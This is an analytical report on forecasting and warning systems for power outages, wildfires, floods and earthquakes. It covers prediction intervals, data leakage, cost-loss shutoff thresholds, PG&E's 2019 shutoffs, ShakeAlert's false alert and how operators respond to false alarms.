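Suppose a utility has forecasts of the number of customers without power in 19 past storms that it did not use to train the model. The 18th smallest error is 6,000 customers, so the utility gives each new forecast a range of 6,000 customers either way. If the next storm is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 errors. It has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the range contains the actual number. With n past storms and a permitted failure rate α, the utility ranks the errors from smallest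 to largest and uses the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The method works for any distribution of errors, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old storms and the new one is equally likely. So a utility that has recorded 19 thunderstorms cannot expect the range to hold in a hurricane.

Golkar and colleagues used a more flexible version to forecast the share of homes that would lose power if an outage event occurred. Their model first gave each county its own lower and upper estimate, so the range could be wider where the outcome was less certain. They then moved both ends outwards by an amount calculated from the errors of 2023. In 2024 the 90% intervals contained 86.1% of all outcomes, but the shortfall was larger for some types of storm.

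| Type of event | Coverage with one adjustment for all | Coverage with an adjustment for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclones | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| Floods | 58.4% | 83.8% |
| Thunderstorms and similar | 77.7% | 87.5% |
| All events | 86.1% | 88.3% |

Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton hit the US mainland in 2024, and the number of county windows with tropical cyclone outages rose from 448 in 2023 to 1,783. The past errors therefore came mostly from a different kind of weather. The failure didn't show in the overall figure because the intervals worked well for most other events.

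Separate adjustments for each type of storm corrected most of the shortfall and widened the intervals by only 11% on average. Utilities cannot copy this directly, because the researchers took the storm type from reports written afterwards. Utilities would have to infer it from the forecast, and some of the improvement might disappear when they got it wrong.

Another hurricane season could give a figure much higher or lower than 47.6%, because the 1,783 county windows came mainly from a few storms, and neighbouring counties in one hurricane tend to share the same forecast error. But the intervals' coverage also fell as the predicted damage rose, from 90.0% for the mildest tenth of predictions to 75.0% for the most severe tenth. That pattern does not depend on labels assigned after the event.

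Adding more data can make the problem worse. When the researchers included errors from 2022, the year used for training, overall coverage fell from 86.1% to 79.1%. A model makes smaller errors on the data it was trained on, so the intervals became too narrow. A utility with a short record may be tempted to do the same to have more storms in its data.

### Data from the future

Tests of a forecast can also go wrong if the inputs include information that nobody had when the forecast was due, a problem researchers call data leakage. Suppose a model issues a forecast on Monday at noon for Saturday at noon, and one of its inputs is the rain that fell in the previous 72 hours. If the software counts back from Saturday, the total covers Wednesday to Saturday, and the model receives data on part of the storm it is supposed to predict. Counting back from Monday avoids this.

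The mistake is easy to make because joining weather and outage records by date produces it automatically, with no error message. Golkar and colleagues made it on purpose to measure its effect, using a model with only land-surface inputs, including recent rain.

| Forecast | Score with leaked data | Score with data available at the time | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours ahead | 7.75% | 4.52% | 42% |
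| 120 hours ahead | 7.79% | 3.69% | 53% |

The researchers describe this as inflation of 42 to 53%, but those figures are the share of the apparent skill that disappeared after the correction. The leak made the inputs score 1.7 to 2.1 times as high as they did after the correction.

Leaked data also made the state of the land seem a better predictor of outages five days ahead than the weather forecast, whose inputs alone scored 6.25%. Without the leak, the land inputs scored lower than the county averages. Golkar and colleagues do not claim to have found this mistake in any published outage model. They suggest checking for it by comparing each input's value at the time of the forecast with its value at the time of the event. For the 72-hour rain total, the correlation between the two was 0.78 a day ahead but only 0.05 five days ahead, so at five days almost all the information in the leaked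 version came from after the forecast was made.

The researchers' corrected figures still slightly overstate forecast performance. The land-surface data are published several days late, so a utility would have had to use older values than the researchers did.

### Where and when to send repair crews

Before a large storm, utilities ask other utilities for repair crews. The crews travel long distances and need lodging and fuel, so the utility requesting them has to decide early where they will wait. Golkar and colleagues tested how useful their forecasts were for this decision. In the worst tenth of the test year's windows, they placed hypothetical crews in the 10% of counties with the highest outage probability and calculated what share of the total outage burden fell there.

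Better forecasts did not clearly lead to better decisions about where to send crews. Adding land-surface inputs to the weather inputs raised the one-day score by 17.5%, from 10.3% to 12.1%, but the share of the burden in the chosen counties rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval −0.3 to +6.9). An improvement among low-ranked counties raises the score without changing where crews go, because crews go only to the counties at the top of the list. The extra inputs may still help, since the interval includes a gain of almost seven points. The test had 72 windows from 18 storm weeks, too few to detect a modest benefit.

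A utility that waits for a better forecast may lose crews to other utilities. The table shows the share of the burden in the chosen counties, depending on when the utility decides and how many of the crews it receives.

| Decision made | All crews | 80% of crews | 60% of crews | All crews, new outages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours ahead | 35.6% | 30.8% | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| 48 hours ahead | 32.7% | 28.5% | 24.0% | 46.5% |
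| 72 hours ahead | 31.6% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 43.1% |
| 120 hours ahead | 23.8% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 34.7% |

Placing crews with perfect foresight would have captured about 89% of the burden, and using past outage rates alone would have captured about 19%. Five-day forecasts did clearly worse than three-day forecasts. For Hurricane Helene, the share of the burden captured fell from 47.5% with the three-day forecast to 18.7% with the five-day forecast, which spread the crews out and missed most of the worst-hit counties.

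Requesting crews three days ahead and getting all of them was better than requesting them one day ahead and getting 60%. The two choices would be equally good if the late request secured 83.4% of the crews (95% interval 63.3% to 100%). If the true break-even figure is 63.3%, waiting would be better even with a third of the crews gone, but if it is 100%, waiting would gain nothing. A utility should treat 83% as a rough guide and compare it with its own record of late requests.

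Two choices in the calculation shift the break-even figure in opposite directions. The researchers assumed that a utility short of crews would leave out the least important counties, which makes waiting look better than it may be in practice. But the main figures also include outages that began before the decision, which makes waiting look worse. When the researchers counted only counties within 24 hours of the start of an outage, as in the last column, the one-day forecast beat the three-day forecast by a statistically significant 7.5 points.

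The burden adds up the share of homes without power in each county, not the number of people affected, so a rural county at 50% counts as much as Houston at 50%. A utility that wants to reconnect as many customers as possible might choose different counties.

### Thunderstorms

Hurricanes appear in forecasts days ahead, but thunderstorms form quickly and often damage an area much smaller than a county. Golkar and colleagues found them the hardest type to predict after adjusting for how common each type was. In *Early-Warning of Thunderstorm-Driven Power Outages with a Two-Stage Machine Learning Model*, Stanishevska (2025) tried to predict outages in Michigan 48 hours ahead. Her model used measurements from airport weather stations and no weather forecast, so it had to find early signs of storms that might not have formed yet. She trained it on the summer of 2021 and tested it on the summer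 of 2022.

That summer had only four outage peaks of 50,000 customers or more, and the model predicted five. The number of hits depends on how large a timing error is allowed.

| Permitted error in timing | Peaks caught | Peaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours either way | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 36 hours either way | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 48 hours either way | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With a tolerance of 48 hours either way, a warning issued on Monday for Wednesday counts as correct if the peak comes at any time from Monday to Friday. The four periods in which an alarm would count as correct cover up to 16 of the summer's 92 days, so five alarms at random times would catch about one peak on average. Catching three is better than that, but one storm more or less would change the conclusion. Stanishevska reports an interval of 0 to 100% for the detection rate at this setting.

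The model's first stage, which gives a larger sample, filters out county-hours that seem unlikely to have an unusual number of outages two days later. It flagged 47.3% of all county-hours and caught 56.8% of the unusual ones, whereas a random choice of the same size would have caught 47.3%. Of the county-hours it flagged, 6.0% were unusual, compared with 5.0% of all county-hours. Its AUROC was 0.736 on the summer it was trained on but fell to 0.560 on the next, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. One summer was probably too little training data.

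### Asking a language model

Petridis, Obradovic and Kezunovic (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction*, tested whether a general-purpose language model could forecast periods of unusually many outages without outage records. They gave four OpenAI models a description of the weather in central Texas, asked for the probability of such a period in the next 3, 6 or 12 hours, and treated any answer above 50% as an alarm. For comparison, they trained two ordinary classifiers, LightGBM and logistic regression, on the utility's records. About 5% of the time windows were high-risk.

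The table shows the results for 12-hour windows. For the columns marked "weather known", the researchers gave the models the weather that actually occurred during the window, as if the forecast had been perfect.

| Model | Detection rate (windows), current weather only | Precision, current weather only | Detection rate, weather known | Precision, weather known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 48% | 21% | 65% | 29% |
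| Logistic regression | 46% | 20% | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26% | 18% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 10% | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 5% | 93% | 7% |

The setting that the paper calls a weather forecast assumes a perfect forecast, which no utility has, so real results should lie between those of the two settings. With current weather only, LightGBM would have detected about 100 of the 212 high-risk windows in six years and raised roughly 380 false alarms, or one every six days. GPT-4o would have detected about 120 and raised about 1,100 false alarms, or one every two days. GPT-4o-mini had a high detection rate because it flagged nearly every window.

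The trained classifiers were better overall, but the newer language models came fairly close without being given any outage records, so they could be useful to a small utility that has none. The researchers used the same 50% threshold for every language model, and choosing one for each model might have improved the balance between false alarms and missed events. OpenAI released these models in 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

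Petridis and colleagues also see a benefit in the short explanation that comes with each answer, such as heavy rain and strong gusts. They did not test whether it helped operators make better decisions, and a plausible explanation could make a false alarm more convincing. The study also provides little evidence about extreme conditions, because the researchers left out February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri cut power to millions of people for days.

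### Wildfire spread beyond the laboratory

The Palisades and Eaton fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures around Los Angeles in January 2025. Wind gusts reached 70 to 80 mph, with isolated gusts near 100. California's wildfire-safety regulator asked its advisory board whether utilities' risk models could handle such conditions. *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, 2026), a final staff draft from May 2026, addresses that question. The board's agenda lists the draft for possible adoption (Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, 2026).

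The staff reviewed how PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric estimate the damage a fire would do after it started. They did not review the companies' estimates of how likely a power line is to start one.

Utilities choose which lines to bury or insulate over several years using planning models that simulate fires on selected past days. PG&E uses 571 of the worst weather days from 2003 to 2022, and San Diego Gas & Electric uses 125 from 2013 to 2021. Southern California Edison uses between 29 and 464 days from 1980 to 2021 for each climate zone. Using real days guarantees a realistic mix of wind, heat and dry vegetation. But all three periods end before January 2025, and the simulations can't cover combinations of conditions that have not yet occurred.

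A second weakness of the simulations is that they rely on the Rothermel equations, which researchers developed from laboratory fires in winds below 12 mph. The staff equate this with about 30 mph in the field, which is the fairer figure to compare with the Los Angeles winds. Gusts are also brief peaks, not average speeds. Even so, the Los Angeles winds were far outside the range of the equations' data. In very strong winds, the equations can produce unrealistically long, thin fires.

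They also leave out embers, which strong wind can carry far ahead of the flames to start new fires. Modellers can add a separate calculation for embers, but it was designed for flat or gently rolling ground and works poorly in steep country.

Errors are large even in more ordinary fires. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Recommendations to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety* (2025) cites a study of Technosylva's fire-spread model, which all six of California's investor-owned utilities use. The model mispredicted how fast fires spread by 47% on average, and by 37% after the researchers adjusted one type of vegetation in the model. Because the utilities share this model, they could all underestimate the same kind of fire. The board recommended comparing several models.

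Technosylva disputed part of the criticism in its comments on the 2026 draft, saying that its models capture wind-driven fires particularly well and that it had evaluated more than 5,000 fires. It also cited fire researchers who proposed an error of about 35% as a reasonable standard for predicting how fast a fire spreads. The staff replied that the study Technosylva relied on counted any wind above 18.6 mph as high. They accepted that a 35% error might be good enough for daily operations, where experts can adjust the result, but not for planning. For planning, they would rather test the predicted outline of the fire, which utilities use to calculate how many homes would be lost.

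Simulating more extreme days might not change a utility's plans, because state rules require utilities to use the expected value, which is the average loss weighted by probability. Suppose every fire from one power line destroys ten homes, while 99 out of 100 fires from another destroy none and the hundredth destroys 1,000. The expected loss is ten homes per fire for both lines, even though only the second can destroy a town. San Diego Gas & Electric told the staff that adding extreme scenarios would barely change its expected values. The staff therefore recommend that utilities also rank their lines by the worst outcomes and report whether the order changes.

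The staff also recommend treating absolute risk values with caution, testing alternatives to the spread models, and following the board's 2025 advice, which includes reporting the full range of simulated losses instead of a single number. They have good reason to distrust the single numbers, since utilities had reported some to 15 decimal places.

The draft makes no recommendation on the operations models that utilities use from day to day, including for power shutoffs. The staff reason that these models use current forecasts instead of selected past days, and that meteorologists and field crews check the results. They also note that once a forecast passes the threshold for action, it may not matter by how much. These arguments are about how utilities use the models and don't test their accuracy. If a forecast wrongly stayed below the threshold, the utility would still miss the event.

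### Floods

Flood forecasts follow a similar chain, from rainfall to river flow to water depth at a particular site. In 2024 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI model could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges up to five days ahead. Its five-day forecasts were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day forecasts from GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system. This matters because most of the world's rivers have no gauge.

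*AIFL* (2026) describes a newer AI model that predicts daily river flow worldwide. Its developers tested it on 2,003 river basins from January 2021 to September 2024. All of the basins have gauges, so the test does not show whether the model works on rivers without them, which is what the Google study mainly claimed for its own model.

The weather inputs also made the test easier than real forecasting. The model predicts river flow ten days ahead, but the inputs for all ten days were as good as a one-day weather forecast. In real use, the rain forecast for day ten would be much worse than for day one. The test therefore measures how well the model turns rain into river flow, but not how well the weather forecast and the model together predict flow ten days ahead. The score of 0.70 that the developers quote for GloFAS, on a scale where 1 is perfect, has the same limitation because it comes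 from reconstructions of past weather.

Even with an accurate flow forecast, a utility could not predict whether a substation will flood without also knowing the height of the site, its flood defences and the path the water takes. Golkar and colleagues' model was relatively poor at predicting where floods would cause outages, which they attribute to its having no information on how water moves through rivers or which structures were exposed. Operators could check a forecast more directly by recording the water level at their own sites, but collecting many examples would take a long time at a site that floods once in 20 years.

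## When does a forecast justify cutting power or stopping trains?

A forecast gives the probability of a disaster, but someone still has to decide how high it must be before they cut power or slow a train. The right threshold can be as low as 1% for one action and above 30% for another, depending on the disruption and expense the action would cause and the harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

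Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the emergency happens, and that it prevents a loss L if the emergency does happen. If p is the probability of the emergency, doing nothing costs pL on average and acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C / L

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. Allan Murphy analysed it in 1977, and David Richardson used it in 2000 to estimate the value of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts to different users.

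If a shutoff costs $20 million and would prevent a $2 billion fire, the threshold for ordering it is a 1% chance of fire. At that probability, 100 shutoffs cost $2 billion and prevent one fire on average, so they break even. In the other 99 cases, no fire would have started with the power on, so nearly everyone who loses power may feel that it was for nothing, even if every decision was right.

Under the same rule, acting on an alarm pays only if the alarm's precision is above C/L. Suppose a utility's lines would start a $2 billion fire on each of five days out of 1,000 windy ones. A warning system flags 100 of the 1,000 days, including four of the five fire days, so its precision is 4%. The table shows the total cost of shutoffs and fires.

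| Cost of one shutoff | Never act | Act on every warning | Act with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 billion | $4 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 million | $10 billion | $12 billion | $0.5 billion |

Richardson's measure divides the saving from a forecast by the saving from perfect foresight. With the cheaper shutoff, acting on the warnings achieves 61% of the possible saving, even though 96 of them were false. The more expensive shutoff costs 5% of the loss it would prevent (C/L). This is higher than the share of warnings that were correct (the precision), so the utility would do better to ignore them.

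### Errors in the probability and the cost

An error in the probability leads to a wrong decision when it moves the forecast across the threshold, which can happen even if the model has a good AUROC. If the forecast is 1.2% but fires follow in only 0.6% of such cases, the utility spends $20 million to prevent an average loss of $12 million. If errors in PG&E's three factors combined to halve its fire forecast, a true probability of 1.5% would appear as 0.75%. The utility would then leave the power on and accept an expected loss of $30 million to save $20 million.

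The cost of an outage is also hard to estimate. *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk* (Vilgalys, 2023) studies shutoffs by California's three largest private utilities from 2013 to 2021. The utilities state in regulatory filings that the cost rises in proportion to both the number of customers who lose power and how long they are without it. But the calculations Vilgalys found in reports written after shutoffs used only the number of customers, so a two-hour outage would cost as much as a four-day one. Both formulas assign the same cost to a household with a home ventilator as to any other.

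The $20 million in the example might cover only lost business. If harm to people who depend on electricity adds another $30 million, the threshold rises to 2.5%, and a forecast of 1.5% no longer justifies the shutoff. The threshold also rises if the shutoff would prevent only part of the loss. Fires can start from other causes during an outage, when people may have no working phone or water pump. If cutting power prevents 80% of the expected fire damage, the original 1% threshold rises to 1.25%.

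Vilgalys found that two of the three utilities cut power more often on circuits in poorer areas, and one cut it more often in areas with more health problems. The results were similar after he controlled for weather and population. A utility that uses an average cost per customer may therefore underestimate the harm in the places it cuts off most. Vilgalys could not estimate the fire damage that the shutoffs prevented, so his results don't show that the shutoffs were unjustified.

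The utility's costs can also differ from society's. Under California law, utilities pay for damage from fires their equipment starts, while customers bear most of the cost of an outage. If a shutoff cost the company only $1 million in lost sales, it would make financial sense for the company whenever the chance of a $2 billion fire bill exceeded 0.05%.

### How a California shutoff works

PG&E starts with its forecast of outages, ignitions and fire growth, and also checks whether weather and vegetation meet minimum conditions. *Data-Driven Analysis of Wildfire Post-Event Reports*, by Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania, compares the conditions that PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric reported.

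| Forecast condition | PG&E | San Diego Gas & Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained wind | above 19 mph | above 25 mph |
| Peak gusts | above 30 mph | above 35 mph |
| Relative humidity | below 30% | below 20% |
| Moisture in small dead branches | below 9% | below 7% |
| Moisture in chamise, a live shrub | below 90% | below 79% |

San Diego Gas & Electric waits for more extreme conditions on every measure in the table. It doesn't necessarily accept more risk, because the same wind may do less damage to sturdier lines or where there are fewer trees.

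Meteorologists, fire scientists and data scientists then weigh the expected fire damage against the expected cost of the outage. According to Vilgalys, they use machine-learning models, fire simulations and reports from service crews. More than 98% of the shutoffs he studied took place during a Red Flag Warning, which the National Weather Service issues for dangerous fire weather. The utility later has to show the regulator how it weighed the harms and benefits.

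State guidelines ask utilities to notify emergency agencies two to three days ahead, where possible, and customers one to two days ahead. The forecasts behind these early notices are less accurate than those used for the final decision. As a result, some people will be warned of a shutoff that doesn't happen, and others may lose power with little notice.

Once the wind drops, crews inspect the lines before switching them back on, because a branch that fell on a dead line could start a fire when the current returns. After a shutoff in October 2019, PG&E inspected nearly 25,000 miles of distribution lines and 2,500 miles of transmission lines, according to T&D World's *15 Things You Need to Know About PG&E's Public Safety Power Shutoff*. The harm a shutoff does therefore depends partly on how quickly crews can inspect the lines.

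Before a utility can compare a power line with a risk threshold, it also has to choose how to score the whole line. A long line crosses many squares on a fire-risk map, but the utility may have to switch off all of it. In *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data*, Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues (2024) give an example of three lines that tie when scored by their riskiest square, at 100 each. One has the highest average risk, 67, but a longer line has the highest total, 420.

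Researchers tested two ways of choosing which power lines to switch off, using a synthetic model of California's transmission network and a year of real fire-risk maps. Switching off every line above a fire-risk threshold interrupted about five times as much electricity supply as choosing the lines together to minimise outages, for the same total fire risk. The second method can account for other routes by which electricity reaches a town. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the threshold they chose switched off 10 to 100 times as many lines as utilities have historically. The model also assumed that every line was equally likely to fail.

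### PG&E's shutoffs in October 2019

PG&E carried out three large shutoffs in less than a month. The customer figures below come from the *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021), issued by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities. The damage figures come from PG&E.

| Shutoff | Customers without power | Customers allegedly given no advance notice | Cases of damage or hazard found |
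|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 October | 729,000 | 23,000 | 116 |
| 23–25 October | 177,000 | 1,900 | 26 |
| 26 October–1 November | 941,000 | 28,600 | 554 |

A customer is an account, so more people lost power than the table shows, and some accounts are counted in more than one row. Many people went without electricity for nearly a week. Vilgalys's figures for all of PG&E's 2019 shutoffs give an average of about 56 hours without power per affected customer.

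In May 2021 an administrative law judge at the CPUC set a $106 million penalty for PG&E's handling of three power shutoffs. PG&E's notices told customers to look for information on its website, which failed for most of the first shutoff. Its outage maps were inaccurate, and emergency agencies could not reach the portals it was supposed to use to share data with them. The judge found that PG&E had given no advance notice of the shutoffs to about 50,000 customers and 1,100 Medical Baseline customers, a group that includes people who rely on electrical medical equipment.

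The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that PG&E argued it had notified more than 97% of those affected. This is consistent with the table, in which 53,500 of 1,847,000 customers in total, or about 3%, received no notice. The company also said it had acted quickly to restore the website.

The judge subtracted $86 million that PG&E had already credited to customers at the governor's demand, leaving $20 million. The CPUC (2021) announced that $6.4 million of this would go to Medical Baseline customers, $12.2 million to customers in the affected areas generally, and $1.4 million to a programme that supplies backup batteries. In September 2021 the commission approved the final decision with the same net penalty, according to CPUC's *Disposition Letter for PG&E AL 6399-E*.

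The violations concerned communication, so the penalty is not evidence that PG&E's forecasts were wrong. In an earlier report, the CPUC's safety staff also did not judge whether cutting the power was reasonable. According to RCRC, an association of rural California counties, the staff said this would require a far more extensive inquiry.

In June 2021 the CPUC examined how PG&E and the other two large utilities had weighed the harms before shutting off power. The CPUC (2021) ordered them to give up revenue from electricity they fail to sell during future shutoffs. This makes each shutoff more expensive for the company, which moves its threshold for cutting power a little closer to the one that would be best for society.

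PG&E's shutoffs affected about two million customers in 2019, 646,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2021, according to Vilgalys, who counts customers once for each shutoff they experienced. Better targeting may explain some of this decline, but so may differences in the weather.

### A fire on a line left on

On 23 October, in its second shutoff that month, PG&E cut power to smaller distribution lines around Geyserville in Sonoma County. It kept a high-voltage transmission line running because the forecast wind did not reach the company's shutoff limit for such lines. That line started the Kincade fire that night. The fire burned more than 77,000 acres and destroyed about 374 structures, according to the CPUC.

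PG&E first reported a fault on the line and a broken cable on one of its towers, but this did not establish the cause of the fire. In 2020 the state fire agency, Cal Fire, concluded that the line had caused it. PG&E accepted this conclusion but denied committing a crime, and prosecutors later dropped the criminal charges as part of a civil settlement. The CPUC also approved a $125 million settlement between PG&E and the commission's safety staff over violations related to the ignition. Of this, $85 million was for removing abandoned transmission equipment, a cost PG&E may not recover from customers.

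Cal Fire's finding shows what caused the fire, but not whether PG&E's decision was reasonable given the forecast it had. If the threshold for cutting power is a 1% risk of fire and the forecast is an accurate 0.5%, leaving the power on will still lead to a fire about once in 200 times. The Eaton fire of January 2025 is a less useful example because Khan and colleagues describe the role of utility equipment there only as alleged.

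### The outcome nobody can see

If a utility cuts power and no fire follows, the shutoff may have prevented one, or there may not have been a fire anyway. A utility that cuts power whenever the forecast chance of a fire exceeds 1% therefore can't test the forecasts that lead to shutoffs. It can check the forecast's calibration only on days when the chance is 1% or lower.

The missing outcomes can also make the next model worse. If engineers record the hours of a shutoff as hours without an ignition, the model may learn that the driest, windiest weather is safe. If they exclude those hours, the model has fewer examples of dangerous weather to learn from.

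PG&E carried out no shutoffs before 2018 in Vilgalys's data, so the company can compare forecasts for those years with the fires that happened. But trees have grown and crews have replaced equipment since then, so a model that did well on old fires may do less well now. Leaving the power on in a random selection of dangerous lines would provide a fair test, but the public would rightly object.

### Damage found afterwards

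PG&E instead cites the damage its crews find before they restore power. It distinguishes damage, such as a tree that falls on a line and breaks equipment, from hazards, such as a branch hanging in the wires. Its inspectors found about one case for every 240 miles of line after the first October shutoff, and PG&E reported one for every 300 miles after the second.

The headline of PG&E's *Final Update for 10/9 PSPS Event* (2019) says the 116 cases show "Potential Wildfires Were Averted", but the text describes them only as possible sources of ignition. *PG&E Says Shutoffs Likely Avoided Arcing* (Laezman, 2019) reports that PG&E estimated in a court filing that 56 of the cases would probably have caused arcing, a discharge of electricity through the air. The trade publication Utility Dive reports 44 cases in which damage from vegetation could have caused arcing.

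An arc does not always start a fire, and most fires stay small. Suppose each of the 56 arcs had a 5% chance of starting a fire, and each fire had a 2% chance of becoming a $2 billion disaster. The shutoff would then have prevented an expected loss of $112 million, or about $150 for each customer who lost power. With the same damage count but chances of 20% and 10%, the expected loss would be $2.2 billion, or about $3,100 per customer. The smaller loss might not justify days without electricity, but the larger one probably would.

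The count is also uncertain. Crews inspect lines closely after a shutoff, so they may find problems that were there before the storm. They may also miss dangers that leave no trace, such as two wires that blew together and would have sparked if live. In an amended report on its June 2019 shutoff, PG&E acknowledged that recording damage was a new process and that field teams used different formats. The company appears to have corrected its total for the late October shutoffs from 328 to 554.

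The CPUC's safety staff published Technosylva's *2019 PSPS Event*, a simulation of possible fires, but said they had not independently validated its findings. Technosylva's fire-spread model also makes large errors in ordinary fires. A more useful test would compare damaged lines that stayed on with damaged lines that PG&E had shut off, in similar wind and vegetation, because the live lines would show how often a given kind of damage starts a fire.

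### Reconstructing a utility's decisions

Khan and colleagues tried to infer the rules behind power shutoffs from the reports utilities file afterwards. They trained a support vector machine on PG&E's reports from 2021 to 2024 to predict whether the company went ahead with a shutoff or cancelled it. Each case was one circuit on one day for which PG&E had warned customers.

The model was right in 92.5% of the test cases, with a 95% interval of 88.1% to 96.2%. PG&E went ahead with the shutoff in 88.6% of all cases, so always predicting a shutoff would have been right almost as often, at a rate within that interval. The model correctly predicted only half the cancellations.

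In a separate comparison, removing the vegetation moisture inputs reduced accuracy from 93.1% to 88.7%, while removing the simulated fire behaviour did not reduce it. PG&E's decisions may therefore follow dryness more closely than fire simulations. The evidence is weak because there were few cancellations and the inputs partly overlap.

Khan and colleagues also grouped the cases by the utility's own risk estimates. They recommend reviewing one group of 152 cases with low ignition probabilities, where only about 20% of proposed shutoffs went ahead. But the groups may reflect errors in the data. The researchers define a combined fire score as ignition probability multiplied by fire potential, yet the group with the highest average ignition probability, 0.52, has a lower score than two groups with a probability of 0.003. Mixed units or filled-in missing values could explain the mismatch.

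A better model of PG&E's decisions would not show whether those decisions were right. The data also leave out days when the company never warned customers, including any when it should have. San Diego Gas & Electric reported only the shutoffs it carried out, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the model's 100% accuracy on that company's cases is meaningless. If utilities had to report every shutoff they considered, with the forecast available at the time, a regulator could at least check whether they treated similar risks alike.

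### Slowing trains for earthquakes

Slowing trains doesn't affect whether an earthquake happens, so a railway can check afterwards whether each alert was correct. Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which runs trains in and around San Francisco, receives alerts from ShakeAlert, a system the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates. ShakeAlert's sensors, like the seismometers on Japan's high-speed lines, detect an earthquake that has already begun, and software then estimates its location and size.

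BART's trains run automatically at up to 70 mph. An earthquake alert slows them to 27 mph without human intervention, according to BART's drill announcement, *October 16* (2025). At that speed a train has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 70 mph and needs much less distance to stop.

BART says its trains return to normal speed in less than five minutes after a small earthquake. After a large one, operators hold their trains or drive slowly to the next station while crews inspect the track. Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026) reports delays of up to 20 minutes after an earthquake on 2 February 2026.

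On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers near the California border. Faulty communications between Reno and the data-processing centres produced false readings from three of them, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reports that phones received the alert before scientists could check it and remove the event. USGS describes no effect on trains.

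ShakeAlert's main algorithms use seismological formulas and fixed templates, and USGS doesn't mention a learned model in its account of the false alert. The AI Incident Database's *ShakeAlert* page still lists it as an AI incident. The false alert is more useful as evidence about automatic warnings in general, including warnings from learned models that combine many sensors.

As with combined detectors, agreement between sensors means much less if they can fail together. Suppose each of the five had a one in 1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. If their failures were independent, the chance of all five being wrong at once would be one in 10¹⁵. If three of them always failed together because of a shared communications fault, the chance would be one in a billion, a million times higher.

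Seismologists at Berkeley counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019, according to Briefly's *Earthquake alert that startled Oakland this morning was a false alarm* (2025). If that false alarm, in December, was the only one, more than 99% of alerts were correct.

Even a much less accurate system could justify slowing trains. Suppose an alert delays 20,000 passengers by 20 minutes each, and their time is worth $20 an hour. The delay costs about $133,000. If slowing down would prevent a $100 million derailment, it is worthwhile when the chance of that derailment is above about 0.13%. The delay totals less than 7,000 passenger-hours, compared with about 111 million hours that PG&E's customers spent without power in the 2019 shutoffs.

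A utility usually has days to examine a storm forecast, but once it cuts power, it cannot restore it safely until crews have inspected the lines. A railway may have only seconds to act on an earthquake alert, but if the alert is false, it can reverse its response within minutes. Stopping trains completely is riskier than slowing them, because hard braking can injure standing passengers and a train may stop in a tunnel. Frequent false slowdowns would also be expensive. At one a day, the delays in the example would cost about $49 million a year, and the system would have to prevent a $100 million derailment every two years to break even.

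## Can human operators catch the system's mistakes?

Operators can catch many of a warning system's mistakes if they have enough time and some other way to check what is happening. Without these, they often fail. They may ignore a real alarm after too many false ones (alarm fatigue), or they may trust the system too much (overreliance), accepting a wrong recommendation or assuming that no alarm means the plant is safe. Raising the alarm threshold can reduce alarm fatigue by producing fewer false alarms, but it also makes the absence of an alarm weaker evidence that the plant is safe.

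### Ignoring alarms after many false ones

False alarms make people slower to respond to the next alarm, but this isn't always harmful. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small display for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. In the second, a lower alert threshold cut the misses to four but raised the false alarms to 16. The pilots complied less readily with the second alert, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task.

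In other experiments, aids improved people's performance in some cases and worsened it in others. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) collected 12 studies for the FAA and expressed the results as Cohen's d, the difference between average performance with and without an aid, divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A negative d means people did worse with the aid. The table shows some of the aids that raised false alarms. Where a row has more than one result, the researchers measured performance in several ways.

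| Participants and task | Precision of the aid | Other tasks at the same time | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, simulated flight | 56% | Yes | −2.2 and −2.4 |
| Pilots and students, drone operation | 67% | Yes | −0.8 and −0.4 |
| Certified air traffic controllers | 75% | Yes | +0.5 |
| Experienced drivers | 56% | No | +1.1 |
| Volunteers, baggage screening | 47% | No | +0.6 to +2.5 |
| Students, visual search | 23% | No | +1.0 and +1.8 |

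In these rows, false alarms did harm only when people had other work to do, as control-room operators usually do. The controllers were busy too, but checking for conflicts was their main task. All the aids had a precision of at least 23%, but a detector of rare attacks may have a precision of 1% or less. The experiments therefore don't show how people respond to alarms that are nearly always false.

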